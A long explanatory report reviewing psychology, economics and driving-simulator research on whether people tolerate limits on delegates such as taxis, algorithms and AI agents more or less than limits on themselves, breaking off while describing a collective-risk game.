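# Whether people accept limits on AI agents acting for them that they would reject for themselves

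## What is being compared, and why might delegation change the answer?

A person who drives at 75 miles per hour where the limit is 65 will often ride contentedly in a taxi that keeps to 65 on the same road. People hand over many tasks to drivers, brokers and machines, and lately to AI agents. These agents take actions for a user, such as booking a flight or paying a bill, as well as answering questions. These helpers usually work under rules. A taxi firm forbids its drivers to speed, and an AI developer trains its agent to refuse to forge a reference. The same customers may break such rules when they act for themselves. Are they more or less willing to accept the rules when someone or something else does the work? Psychologists, economists and road-safety researchers have relevant evidence, though few have asked this question directly.

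The answer matters to anyone who builds agents. If people tolerate more restraint in a delegate than in themselves, a developer can make a cautious agent without driving users away. If they tolerate less, users will try to turn the limits off or switch to another developer's agent.

### Terms

In the taxi case, the passenger is the *principal*, the person for whom someone else does the task, and the driver is the *delegate*, the person or machine that does it. Economists call any delegate an *agent*, so a "human agent" in an economic experiment is a human delegate. Elsewhere in this report, *agent* means an AI system that takes actions for a user.

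A *limit* is any rule or cap that excludes some ways of doing a task, whoever set it. A *refusal* is the narrower case in which the delegate declines a particular request when the principal makes it. The taxi firm's rule against speeding is a limit, and the driver's "no" to a passenger who is late for a flight is a refusal. An *advisory* limit warns but leaves the action possible, like a chime when the car passes 65. An *intervening* limit resists or blocks the action, like a governor on the engine. An *override* lets the principal suspend a limit, once or permanently.

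The quantity at issue is the *acceptance gap*:

acceptance gap = acceptance of a limit on a delegate − acceptance of the same limit on oneself

In an invented example, a researcher asks 100 habitual speeders whether they would accept a speed cap of 65. Thirty would accept it on their own car, and eighty would accept it on a taxi they ride in. The gap is 80 − 30 = +50 percentage points. If only twenty accepted it on the taxi, the gap would be −10 points.

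An average like this does not show how each person answered both questions. If 80 of the hundred accept the cap for the taxi and 30 accept it for themselves, anywhere from 50 to 70 accept it only for the taxi, and as many as 20 could accept it only for themselves. Finding the actual numbers requires asking the same people both questions. The gap can also be positive when almost nobody accepts the limit. If 15 accept it for the taxi and 5 for themselves, the gap is +10.

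### Three things that studies measure

"Acceptance" covers several kinds of behaviour. Researchers can ask people what limits they would accept, watch what they tell a delegate to do when the instruction has consequences, or give them a limit they can turn off and check later who has left it on. Each measure would give a different gap between the limits people accept for an agent and those they accept for themselves. For example, the same passenger might say in a survey that taxis should obey the speed limit, urge his driver to hurry to the airport, and leave a "calm driving" setting on for a year because he never noticed it.

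There is direct evidence that people's stated desire for control does not predict how much they will pay for it. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) reports online experiments with 1,422 people. Each participant first made ten choices between lotteries, which were used to find two lotteries the participant valued equally. The experiments then measured how much the participant would pay to pick between those two personally, or to have someone else pick. Because the participant valued both lotteries equally, neither payment could buy a better outcome. Some 53.8% paid to choose for themselves, 27.1% paid to have another person choose, and the remaining 19.1% would pay for neither. Participants' answers to standard questionnaires, on matters such as the desire for control and the sense of being in charge of one's life, were unrelated to what they paid. Survey respondents'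 statements that they like to be in control are therefore weak evidence of what they would give up to keep it.

People can also like an assistant without following it. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser proposed moves, in another an AI commented on the player's own moves, and in another an AI delegate could act for the player. Players decided privately at every turn whether to use the AI. Asked which version they preferred, 44% named the adviser and 19% the delegate, yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. Players often changed or ignored the adviser's good proposals, so the preference figures alone would overstate how far they accepted its help.

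An off switch changes who delegates. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a market pricing experiment in which between 45% and 86% of participants handed the decision to an algorithm, and significantly more did so when they could override it. So a company that counts how many customers leave a limit on is sampling from a group that the off switch helped attract. Inertia also inflates the count, because it includes customers who never open the settings menu along with those who approve of the limit.

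### Who sets the limit, and whom it protects

The passenger, the carmaker or the legislature can set a speed cap of 65, and people may feel differently about it depending on who does. The cap can also benefit different people. The table gives an example of each combination of source and beneficiary.

| Who sets the limit | Mainly protects the principal | Mainly protects others |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | "Spend no more than $200 on the hotel" | "Don't ring anyone after nine at night" |
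| The maker | An AI agent declines to enter its user's bank password on an unfamiliar site | An AI agent declines to write fake reviews for its user's shop |
| The state | A seat-belt law | A speed limit outside a school |

Economic theory mostly concerns the top row. Since Jensen and Meckling (1976), economists have treated delegation as a trade-off in which the principal saves attention but runs the risk that the delegate, who is hard to monitor, will pursue other aims. The principal sets limits to reduce that risk. As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, points out, this theory assumes that the organisation that delegates sets the boundaries and can revise them. That assumption fails when an AI developer builds in a limit that the user can neither see nor change, because the delegate then also answers to the developer. We can therefore infer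 little about how users will respond to a developer's limits from their approval of limits they set themselves.

Whom a limit protects matters because it determines what the principal gets in return. A passenger whose taxi driver keeps to the speed limit of 65 arrives later but is safer. A shopkeeper whose agent declines to write fake reviews loses the reviews and gains nothing, unless she cares about the people they would fool. Many limits protect both the principal and other people, as the speed limit does. The passenger may therefore accept it more for his own safety than out of respect for the rule.

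### Why people might accept more limits on a delegate

The most developed reason to expect a positive gap comes from psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of *reactance*, the urge to regain a freedom that one feels someone has threatened or taken away. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, give the standard account in four steps. A person believes he has a freedom. Something then threatens it, as social pressure does, or eliminates it, as a ban does. The person feels reactance, and he tries to restore the freedom. He may do the forbidden thing more. For example, after American states raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, students who had become too young to drink drank more. He may also watch others do it instead, or turn hostile towards whoever made the rule. The forbidden option often starts to look more attractive. According to Steindl, Jonas and colleagues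 (2015), in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, how strongly people feel reactance depends on how important the freedom is and how large the threat seems.

Delegation matters at the earliest step of reactance theory, where a freedom counts only if the person knows of it and feels able to use it. A driver who can go at 75 loses that freedom when his car has a limiter. As a taxi passenger, he doesn't control the speed, so the taxi firm's speed limit removes nothing he thought he could do at that moment, and the theory predicts little or no reactance.

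However, people can feel reactance on someone else's behalf. Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2015), in *Observing the restriction of another person*, randomly assigned 197 people in Salzburg to three groups. One group imagined that a personnel manager refused, for no apparent reason, to invite them to a job interview. Another imagined the same thing happening to a friend, and a control group imagined getting the job. Participants then rated their reactance from 1 to 5. Those with an Austrian or German background averaged 4.31 for themselves and 4.01 for the friend, against 1.48 in the control group. Arabic immigrants averaged 4.32 for themselves and 4.65 for the friend, against 1.68 in the control group. The difference between self and friend was not statistically significant in either cultural group.

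It is doubtful how far this carries over to delegates. The friend wants the job and is hurt by the refusal, but few passengers think a speed limit harms their driver, and a machine has no career to lose. Steindl and colleagues also describe experiments in which people's heart rates rose immediately when they were restricted themselves, but only after a delay when someone else was, as if they first had to imagine the other person's position, which a passenger has little reason to do for a taxi.

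The theory also allows a different explanation of the taxi case. Steindl and colleagues report work by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), who found that people rationalise a restriction that is certain to come into effect and resist one that may not. A taxi firm's policy is already in force when the passenger gets in, while a limiter for his own car is usually only a proposal. This difference in certainty, rather than delegation, might be why he accepts the policy and resists the proposal.

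Two other reasons for a positive gap have nothing to do with freedom. First, a driver under a speed limit loses some of the fun of driving fast and has to make an effort to hold back, while a passenger does neither. The limit affects only the passenger's arrival time, which seldom changes much, and perhaps his unease at speed, since in some driving studies passengers prefer lower speeds than they choose when driving. Second, the timing of the decision differs. A principal often encounters the rule in advance, when she writes her instructions or picks a service, and a rule against overspending looks sensible then. A person doing her own shopping encounters it at the till, after she has chosen the coat she wants.

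### Why they might accept fewer

A person who delegates a task still bears the consequences of any limit on how it is done. If a taxi drives so cautiously that the passenger misses his flight, he misses it just as he would have if he had driven that way himself, and he has also paid the fare. The only thing he gave up by not driving is the part of driving that might have made up for the delay.

Reactance could also have the opposite effect, because people expect a tool to do what they ask. The passenger has no freedom to press the pedal, but he may well believe he is free to tell his driver what to do. A user who has paid for an AI agent probably believes this more firmly. If so, the limit does take away a freedom, and reactance theory predicts anger at the delegate. The prediction therefore depends on which freedom a principal thinks she has, which may depend on when she learns of the limit.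 A passenger who books a firm known for careful driving never comes to believe that he can order the driver to go 75, whereas one who is refused mid-journey already believes it. Evidence about limits that people know of beforehand may therefore not apply to unexpected refusals.

Delegation also distances people from what is done on their behalf. A person who would feel like a cheat if she lied to a customer may feel much less guilt if she sets a sales target and leaves the wording to a machine, and some experiments find that people cheat more through machines than when they act themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a related danger in long chains of AI agents, where a person can keep nominal authority over a decision but lack any "moral connection to the result". If conscience normally makes a rule feel acceptable, and distance weakens conscience, people would see a rule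 on their delegate as just an obstacle. This argument applies mainly to limits that protect others, because self-interest is enough to make people want limits that protect themselves, such as safety rules for a taxi they ride in.

### What the decision itself is worth

All these arguments rest on the assumption that people care about who decides, apart from how things turn out. That is hard to establish, because whoever decides usually gets an outcome they like better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised an experiment that separates the value of deciding from the value of the outcome. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated it in a paper of the same title, which describes the design in detail.

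Each principal plays ten games, each with a different human agent. Whoever holds the decision picks one of two projects, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. They also choose and pay for an effort level between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal starts with the decision and names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over. The decision passes to him only if the effort he has chosen is at least that high. It is in her interest to name the level at which she would be equally well off keeping the decision or delegating it.

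One of the games shows how this works. Success pays the principal 180 points under her own project and 140 under the agent's. Failure pays her 100 in both cases, and an effort of *e* costs 0.01*e*². If she keeps the decision, her best effort is 40, which gives her on average

0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116.

If the agent takes over, picks his own project and works at 40, she bears no cost and gets

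0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116.

A principal who cares only about her average earnings should therefore delegate at 40. Suppose she insists on 60 instead (an invented figure). Delegating at that level would earn her an average of 0.6 × 140 + 0.4 × 100 = 124 points. She requires 8 points, or about 7%, more than she would earn on average by keeping the decision.

She might, of course, just dislike risk. So in the second part of the experiment the principals see the same payoffs and probabilities again as bare lotteries, with no decision to keep or give away. For each lottery they state the smallest sure sum they would take in its place, under a payment rule that rewards honest answers. Call that sum CE(control) for the lottery that matches keeping the decision, and CE(delegation) for the one that matches giving it up on the worst terms the principal had said she would accept. The intrinsic value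 of the decision right is then

[CE(delegation) − CE(control)] / CE(control).

This is zero for someone who cares only about payoffs, whatever her attitude to risk. Bartling and colleagues found an average of 16.7%, and Buffat and colleagues found a statistically indistinguishable 17.0% among 60 principals in Cologne.

The principals in effect demanded more effort from a delegate than they needed to. This is better read as reluctance to give up the decision than as a preference for stricter rules on others. The effort requirement was a condition for handing over the decision, and the principals could have set it high without caring at all how the agent behaved afterwards.

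Later experiments provide mixed evidence on why people pay to make their own choices. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested three motives in France and Japan and found that only the wish to rely on oneself mattered significantly; the wishes for power and for independence from other people did not. If that is right, the loss comes when the principal hands the task over, and a limit on the delegate adds little to it. But when Freundt and colleagues replaced the human delegate with a coin toss, participants paid half as much on average to choose for themselves, so it seems to matter whether another person makes the choice. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) also suggests that it matters. Its participants delegated too little to both a human and an AI, even after learning that the delegates performed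 better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The experiments used different tasks (effort in a joint project, lotteries, hiring and forecasting), which may explain some of the disagreement.

The acceptance gap may partly reflect who chooses to delegate. People who highly value making a decision themselves keep it, so those who delegate are, on the whole, the ones who minded giving it up least, and they may well mind limits less too. A survey comparing taxi passengers with drivers would then find a positive gap even if getting into a taxi changed no one's tolerance for limits.

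### What a clean test needs

A clean test keeps the task, the limit and the stakes the same and varies only who acts. The taxi case holds almost none of these constant. If the police stop the taxi, the driver pays the fine. The passenger can answer his email on the way, so a slow trip wastes less of his time. He may also have taken a taxi because he was in no hurry. Any of these could explain why he is content.

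To compare the two conditions, a researcher has to hold both the limit and the stakes constant. The limit must have the same value, be equally certain and equally easy to override, and people must learn of it at the same point. The delay and any penalty must fall on the principal in both conditions. The researcher also has to randomly assign people to act for themselves or delegate, because people who volunteer to delegate differ from everyone else.

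The comparison also needs a version without the limit, because somebody who rates a speed-capped taxi poorly may just dislike taxis. One remedy is to ask people what they would pay to have the cap lifted. If a person would pay $6 to lift it for an hour of her own driving and $2 for an hour in the taxi (invented figures again), the limit bothers her less when it applies to the delegate, whatever she thinks of taxis.

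Effort and thrill are harder to deal with, because handing over a task partly means giving them up. A psychologist who wants to isolate reactance should try to equalise them, perhaps by using a task as dull as pressing a button, but a company that wants to know whether customers will tolerate a cautious agent should leave the differences in place, because its customers will experience them along with the agent's limits.

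*When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), from the research centre RC Trust, describes a current project that comes close to this design. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis plan to have 3,200 people play four standard games of cooperation and self-interest. Participants either decide for themselves, must delegate to an AI, or may choose whether to delegate. They keep full control of the AI by writing its rules, setting its goals, selecting its training data or composing its prompt. In the first results, delegation made people more generous in the Dictator Game, where one player divides money and the other has no say, but less cooperative in the other three games, where each player's payoff also depends on what the other does.

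These games measure what people instruct a delegate to do, but they include no limit set by an AI's maker or a government. Researchers could add one with a small change, requiring every player to give away a minimum amount. The requirement would bind the player in one condition and the player's AI in the other, and players in both conditions could pay to remove it.

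## Do people want more careful driving when they are not at the wheel?

In driving experiments, people on average want a car they are not driving to go slightly slower, or leave slightly more room, than they would themselves. In two studies that asked about speed, the difference was three or four kilometres an hour. The difference is smaller among people who trust the car. On a real test track, passengers tolerated higher cornering speeds than the ones they chose when they could set the speed themselves.

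Most of these experiments measure how people want to travel, not whether they would accept a limit. Someone who drives at 75 mph and would like his taxi to go 72 may still object to a taxi that cannot exceed 65. The experiments therefore bear on the acceptance gap indirectly, by showing whether people's preferences are closer to what a limit would impose when they are passengers than when they drive.

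### Imagined drivers and imagined passengers

Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers video simulations of driving. They told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Everyone then made choices about speed, following distance, gaps in traffic and overtaking. The imagined drivers chose to go 9.97 km/h faster than the filmed car and the imagined passengers 6.32 km/h faster, according to Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*. The passengers therefore chose a speed about 3.7 km/h lower than the drivers did. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures.

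The groups in the experiment differed in who they imagined was driving. The experiment removed many of the usual differences between a driver and a passenger, because no participant felt the car sway, risked a fine or spent the trip reading.

Horswill and McKenna explain the result by *perceived control*. A driver who believes his own skill will get him out of trouble sees less danger in a given speed, so he accepts a higher one. Psychologists call this belief an illusion of control when his skill does not justify it. A passenger has to rely on somebody else's skill and feels the danger sooner. If this account is right, passengers should welcome a speed cap more than drivers do because they feel the danger more strongly, whether or not reactance also plays a part.

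One result in the original data counts against this account. A driver who overrates his skill should also follow more closely and pull into smaller gaps, but the imagined drivers did not do so to a significant degree. *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* (Hammond and Horswill, 2001) did find that drivers who scored high on a questionnaire about wanting control intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps. But it compared people with different personalities, whereas the account is about the same person as driver and as passenger. Someone who likes being in control may enjoy speed without thinking it is safer when he is driving.

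Starkey and Charlton compared how drivers, passengers and video observers rated danger on a route of about 180 km through rural New Zealand. Thirteen people drove the route, ten rode it as passengers with a research assistant driving, and fourteen watched video clips from it. At thirteen places, a tone prompted each person to rate the danger from 1 (completely at ease) to 10 (about to have a serious accident). Drivers gave the lowest ratings and video observers the highest, a significant difference. Passengers fell in between, and their difference from drivers just missed significance (p = .075), which is weak evidence either way with groups this small. The three groups' ratings differed significantly at only four places, all straight roads with a good view ahead, and not on bends, hills or narrow stretches.

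Even a clear difference between drivers' and passengers' ratings would not have proved that the drivers were under an illusion. Drivers could slow down wherever a road worried them, so a driver who rated a bend as safe after braking for it may have been right. The researchers did not record how fast drivers were going when they gave their ratings.

### How people drive and how they think they drive

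A more direct approach is to record people's driving and then have them ride in a car that replays it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) did this with fifteen students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Each student first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, the students rode as passengers in four simulated self-driving cars. One car replayed the student's own driving and another replayed a different participant's. The other two replayed an aggressive drive and a defensive drive that the researchers had recorded.

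The students did not know that their own driving was among the four. To keep them from recognising it, Basu and colleagues changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the manoeuvres and smoothed out wobbles caused by the oversensitive steering. They also scored each drive for defensiveness by averaging measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at an intersection. After riding in all four cars, students rated how much they would like each one for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving.

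The fifteen students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012). The difference was significant in two of the four test tasks: passing a slow car while another came up fast in the next lane, and stopping at a light before a left turn. In a third task, which also involved passing a slow car, the average choice was slightly more aggressive than the students' own driving. Six students did not prefer another style to their own in any task. The statistical test treated each student's choices in different tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the result look stronger than a sample of fifteen can support.

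In each task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the driving style they believed was their own, and the defensiveness of their preferred style correlated with that of their believed style at *r* = .86. But depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving, and the style they believed was theirs correlated with their actual style at only *r* = .40. One student, watching a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left "more than I would have probably".

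Part of the gap may exist because people misjudge how they drive. Suppose a man drives at 75 mph, believes he drives at 68, and wants his taxi to do 68 too (invented figures). A researcher who compares his driving with his wishes for the taxi would find a difference of 7 mph, even though the man applies the same standard to both and fails to meet it himself. In a survey, he would accept a cap of 68 on his own car as readily as on the taxi, without realizing until it took effect that it would slow him down.

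The correlation of .86 does not show that this explains the whole gap. Two quantities can correlate strongly even if one is always slightly higher, and a menu of four styles is too coarse to reveal a preference for driving 3 km/h slower. A better check is to ask people in words about both their own driving and the car's. Both answers then depend on the same self-image, so any error in it should largely cancel out.

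Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, surveyed 352 people. Respondents described their own driving habits, such as speed, lane changes and following distance, and then answered similar questions about how a self-driving car should behave. Each answer scored 0 if cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive. On highway speed, driving more than 5 mph over the limit scored 1 and staying within 5 mph of it scored 0.5. Respondents averaged 0.482 for themselves and 0.381 for the car. The difference was larger among women (0.470 for themselves and 0.336 for the car) than among men (0.497 and 0.439).

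In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) gave 103 French-speaking drivers short descriptions of trips that varied in road, weather and traffic. For each trip, the drivers said how fast they would want a partly automated car to go and how fast they would drive themselves. The researchers told them that nobody would get a speeding penalty in either case. Participants wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would, both in town and on the motorway.

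A gap therefore remains when people describe themselves, so mistaken self-image cannot fully explain it. The gap may have little to do with obeying a rule. For a motorway in clear weather, where the French limit is 130 km/h, participants gave an average of 128 km/h for themselves and 125 for the car. The average participant was willing to keep to the limit in both roles and just wanted the car to leave a wider margin. But averages hide the habitual speeders, the people whose tolerance is in question.

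Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had fourteen people drive a simulated highway and then adjust an automated car on a touchscreen until they liked how it drove. The automated car ended up driving more slowly and smoothly than its user had, closer to the middle of the lane and farther from the car ahead. This is consistent with people wanting more careful driving when they are not at the wheel, but the car was designed to stay within safety bounds, and a computer holds a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings. Shah and colleagues do not separate what the users chose from what the car would have done anyway.

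### The contrary result on curves

Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018), in *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, found nearly the opposite on a test track in Pennsylvania. Their participants sat in the passenger seat of a minivan and could not see the speedometer. In the first part, a driver took two bends, each at a constant speed picked at random from three set for that bend. Participants pressed a brake pedal when they wanted to slow down, which ended the run.

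In the second part, participants used the accelerator and brake pedals from a video-game set to tell the driver what to do. Pressing a pedal sent beeps to the driver's earphone, and the driver tried to match the request. The beeps came faster when the participant pressed harder, and each pedal had a different pitch. Participants were told to find the highest speed at which they felt comfortable.

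Someone who is comfortable at 45 mph in the first part should choose at least 45 in the second. On the sharper bend, 18 of 25 participants chose a lower speed than one they had not objected to, and on the gentler bend, 7 of 25 did. Nobody who had objected to a speed later chose a higher one.

Dow and colleagues also compared their results with those of a 2005 study by Carol Tan, in which 117 passengers signalled discomfort on the same two bends. The table gives the speed at which half of the responses in Tan's study were "uncomfortable" and the median speed Dow's participants chose.

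| Bend | Passengers uncomfortable half the time (Tan) | Typical speed chosen with pedals (Dow and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper (318 ft radius) | 50.2 mph | 42.1 mph |
| Gentler (545 ft radius) | 60.9 mph | 46.4 mph |

The vehicles may explain some of this. Tan used a Ford saloon, while Dow's van was 21 years old and lurched when it changed gear. Dow and colleagues also excluded three of their 28 participants for holding the accelerator to the floor through a whole run, which removed the people who most wanted to go fast. But excluding three people could not have moved the median by 8 mph, and Dow used the same van and driver in both parts of the experiment.

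Dow and colleagues suggest that people who set the speed feel responsible for it and take more care, while passengers assume that the driver knows what he is doing. If so, drivers in general should choose lower speeds than passengers, but Horswill and McKenna found the reverse. Both results could hold if responsibility makes people more careful only when someone can get hurt, because Horswill and McKenna used video, where nobody could crash. The other studies here that found people wanting a more careful car used simulators or questionnaires, so real danger might narrow or reverse the gap between the care people want from the car and the care they take themselves.

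A simpler explanation is that the experiments asked for different responses. Horswill and McKenna's passengers named the speed they wanted, while Dow's decided whether a speed was bad enough to stop the run. People tolerate a lot that they would never ask for. Suppose a woman would drive a bend at 45, ask her driver to take it at 43, and say nothing until he reached 50. She would look more cautious than a driver in Horswill and McKenna's experiment and bolder than one in Dow's.

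It is also unclear whether Dow's experiment compares acting with delegating at all, because somebody else steered the van throughout. On this reading, participants were instructing a delegate when they had the pedals and accepting what the delegate did when they didn't. The result would then be that people are cautious when they instruct a delegate and lenient about what a delegate decides alone. Starkey and Charlton's real-road ratings showed no significant difference between drivers and passengers on bends, so they give no reason to think that curves themselves reverse the effect.

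The differences in preferred speed are about 2 mph, far too small to explain why a man who drives at 75 is happy to ride in a taxi at 65. He may be showing the same leniency as Dow's passengers, who put up with a speed they had not picked. But their driver went too fast, and Dow and colleagues did not test whether passengers are equally forgiving when a driver goes slower, as he would under a limit.

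### Trust, comfort and spare time

A passenger may want a slow car because he doubts its driver. Delmas and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in automated cars from 1 to 5 and fitted a line to the answers:

preferred speed of the car − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust (in km/h)

People with the lowest level of trust wanted the car to go about 7.8 km/h slower than they would drive themselves. At the highest level, the difference was 0.2 km/h. Trust accounted for 15% of the variation between people. Craig and Nojoumian found a similar pattern. Respondents who distrusted self-driving cars, or felt neutral about them, wanted one that drove less aggressively than they did. Among those who trusted self-driving cars, the difference was not statistically significant.

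This suggests that much of the wish for careful driving is a precaution against a driver of unknown quality. If so, the wish should weaken as passengers gain experience, and users of an AI agent might become less tolerant of its caution once it has proved reliable. However, neither study experimentally varied trust, and people who trust new technology may differ from others in age or temperament, which could also affect how fast they want to go. Caution can also create trust among people who have used driverless taxis. Deng and He (2026) interviewed eighteen users for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. Some felt anxious about having less control, but others felt safer than with a human driver because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law.

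Trust can also lead people to want less careful driving than their own. Peng, Merat and colleagues, in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, describe a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred an automated car that drove faster than they did, in the style of younger people. An older driver may go slowly because her reactions have slowed, and she has no reason to want a car without that problem to go slowly too.

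People may prefer gentler driving as passengers because it is more comfortable, which is harder to separate from the effect of delegation. A driver knows when he is about to brake or turn and a passenger does not, so the same manoeuvre can feel rougher to the passenger. Peng and colleagues had 24 people ride in a moving simulator with recordings of a defensive and an aggressive human driver, and with a machine-learned controller. Participants rated how comfortable and how "natural" each ride felt, with "natural" defined as closest to their own driving.

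Everyone found the defensive driver the most comfortable, including people who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire. Those thrill-seekers found the aggressive driver about as natural as the defensive one, but less comfortable. The researchers did not ask how comfortable the thrill-seekers were when they drove aggressively themselves, so the result cannot show that they prefer more careful driving as passengers than as drivers.

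*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) also found a preference for a more passive style on simulated rural roads, and no support for the idea that people like a car that imitates their own driving. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness and were left out of the results, so the preference for gentle driving among people in general may be even stronger.

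Still, motion cannot fully explain the preference for more careful driving. Basu's simulator did not move, and Horswill and McKenna's participants only watched a screen, yet both experiments found that preference. But if people prefer careful driving for comfort, their preference is weaker evidence that they would accept limits. A car can brake gently and take bends smoothly and still reach 75 mph, so a passenger who wants a smooth ride may not want a speed cap, even though researchers would count him as preferring a defensive style.

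Spare time is the least studied of the three. Delmas and colleagues told participants that they could read or do other things while the automated car drove, which makes a slower trip less of a burden. The passengers in Basu's simulator had nothing to do but watch the road, so free time cannot account for their choices. Relief from the work of driving may matter too. Drivers in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* preferred the system that did not require them to intervene, although it changed lanes quite differently from how they did. None of these experiments varied what passengers could do with their time or gave them a deadline, so people who say they would like a slower car may answer differently when they are late.

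### When the driver can still press the pedal

In some cars, the driver delegates only the speed. The car reads the speed limits while the driver steers and watches the road, and the driver can override it with either pedal. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator test of such a system with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance. The system never exceeded the legal limit on its own. Participants drove a 4.5 km rural route and could speed up, slow down or adjust the set speed.

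Drivers intervened for 54.7% of the driving time. The researchers then switched to a version that learned from each driver's corrections and could exceed the limit where the driver had done so. Interventions fell to 23.0% of the time, and satisfaction with the speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5. Forty of the 43 drivers rated the learning version's speeds more highly.

These percentages somewhat overstate the drivers' impatience, because they include slowing down as well as speeding up, and a driver who raised the set speed once counted as intervening for as long as the new setting lasted. With the learning version, settings carried over from earlier drives did not count as interventions, which explains some of the fall. Every participant also tried the lawful version first. But people who correct a law-abiding car about half the time have not accepted its choices, even though these drivers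 gave the lawful version a general satisfaction score of 3.69 out of 5.

The contrast with contented passengers fits reactance theory, since a driver with a pedal knows he is still free to go faster. It fits the perceived-control account equally well, because he is still steering and may feel that he can handle the extra speed safely. A simpler explanation is that drivers could correct the car with a touch of the foot, while passengers would have to speak up. To distinguish between these explanations, Schwager and colleagues would have had to remove the pedals from the same lawful car for half the participants and ask everyone what speed they wanted.

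## Do people hold machines to stricter or looser rules than they follow themselves?

People hold machines to stricter rules in some situations and looser rules in others, according to experiments that compared people acting for themselves with people instructing a machine to make the same choice. People gave up more comfort for the common good when they programmed a self-driving car than when they made the decision while driving. But when a false report earned a few cents, most people who set a machine's goal with a dial let it cheat, while hardly anyone cheated when making the report themselves.

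These experiments are a cleaner test than the driving studies. The task and payment stayed the same, and in several of them researchers randomly assigned participants to act or delegate. The rules also mostly protect other people, so participants had little selfish reason to want them. The main weakness is that participants were free to break the rules. The researchers counted how many people had a delegate cooperate or tell the truth, and how many did so themselves. They did not test whether people minded having a delegate that was forced to be honest.

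### Programming a car to cooperate

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) ran five computer experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans each played with three other people. When their car came to a stop, players chose whether to turn on the air conditioner. Half made the choice in the moment, and half programmed it in advance. Each player faced the choice ten times and could not talk to the others.

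The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by running their air conditioner, but all of them do worse if everyone runs one than if no one does. Suppose, using invented figures, that an air conditioner gives its owner 2 points of comfort and does 1 point of environmental harm to each of the four players, including the owner. Turning it on gains the owner 2 − 1 = 1 point, whatever the others do. If all four players turn theirs on, each ends up with 2 − 4 = −2 points, compared with 0 if they all leave them off.

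USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that people were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioner off when they programmed the car, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves. Gratch explains that this surprised the researchers because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness.

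De Melo and colleagues think that programming makes small, immediate rewards less prominent, so someone writing instructions for later is less focused on the heat than someone sitting in a hot car and can think more about everyone else. Carne summarises the other four experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. The second supported this explanation, because short-term rewards mattered less to people who were programming. In the third, people could reprogram the car during the game and still cooperated more than those who drove. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs to how the other players had behaved. The same effect appeared in the fifth, which used an abstract game without cars.

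In the third experiment, the effect of programming persisted even when participants could reprogram. This rules out the simple explanation that programming works only because it stops people from changing their decisions, though some participants may just not have bothered to reprogram.

A harder problem is that the experiments changed both who carried out the choice and when the participant made it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a related study by de Melo and colleagues that separated the two. People behaved more fairly through a machine than when dealing with others directly. But the result was the same when they only listed in advance what they would do in each situation, without being told they were programming anything. The stricter standard therefore seems to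 come from planning ahead, which people can also do for themselves. A shopper who sets her own budget the night before might choose the same limit she would give a shopping agent.

*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a Chinese study, also found more cooperation among people who programmed a car in advance. When the car made the decisions and participants could change them, participants ended up cooperating more if the car had started out more cooperative. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to a carmaker setting a limit that owners can override. Participants kept at least some of the car's initial cooperation, but inertia could explain this as well as approval could.

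### Delegates in a game of shared risk

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game in which cooperation also protects the player. Six people start with 40 units of money each. In every one of ten rounds, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone has a 90% chance of losing that money.

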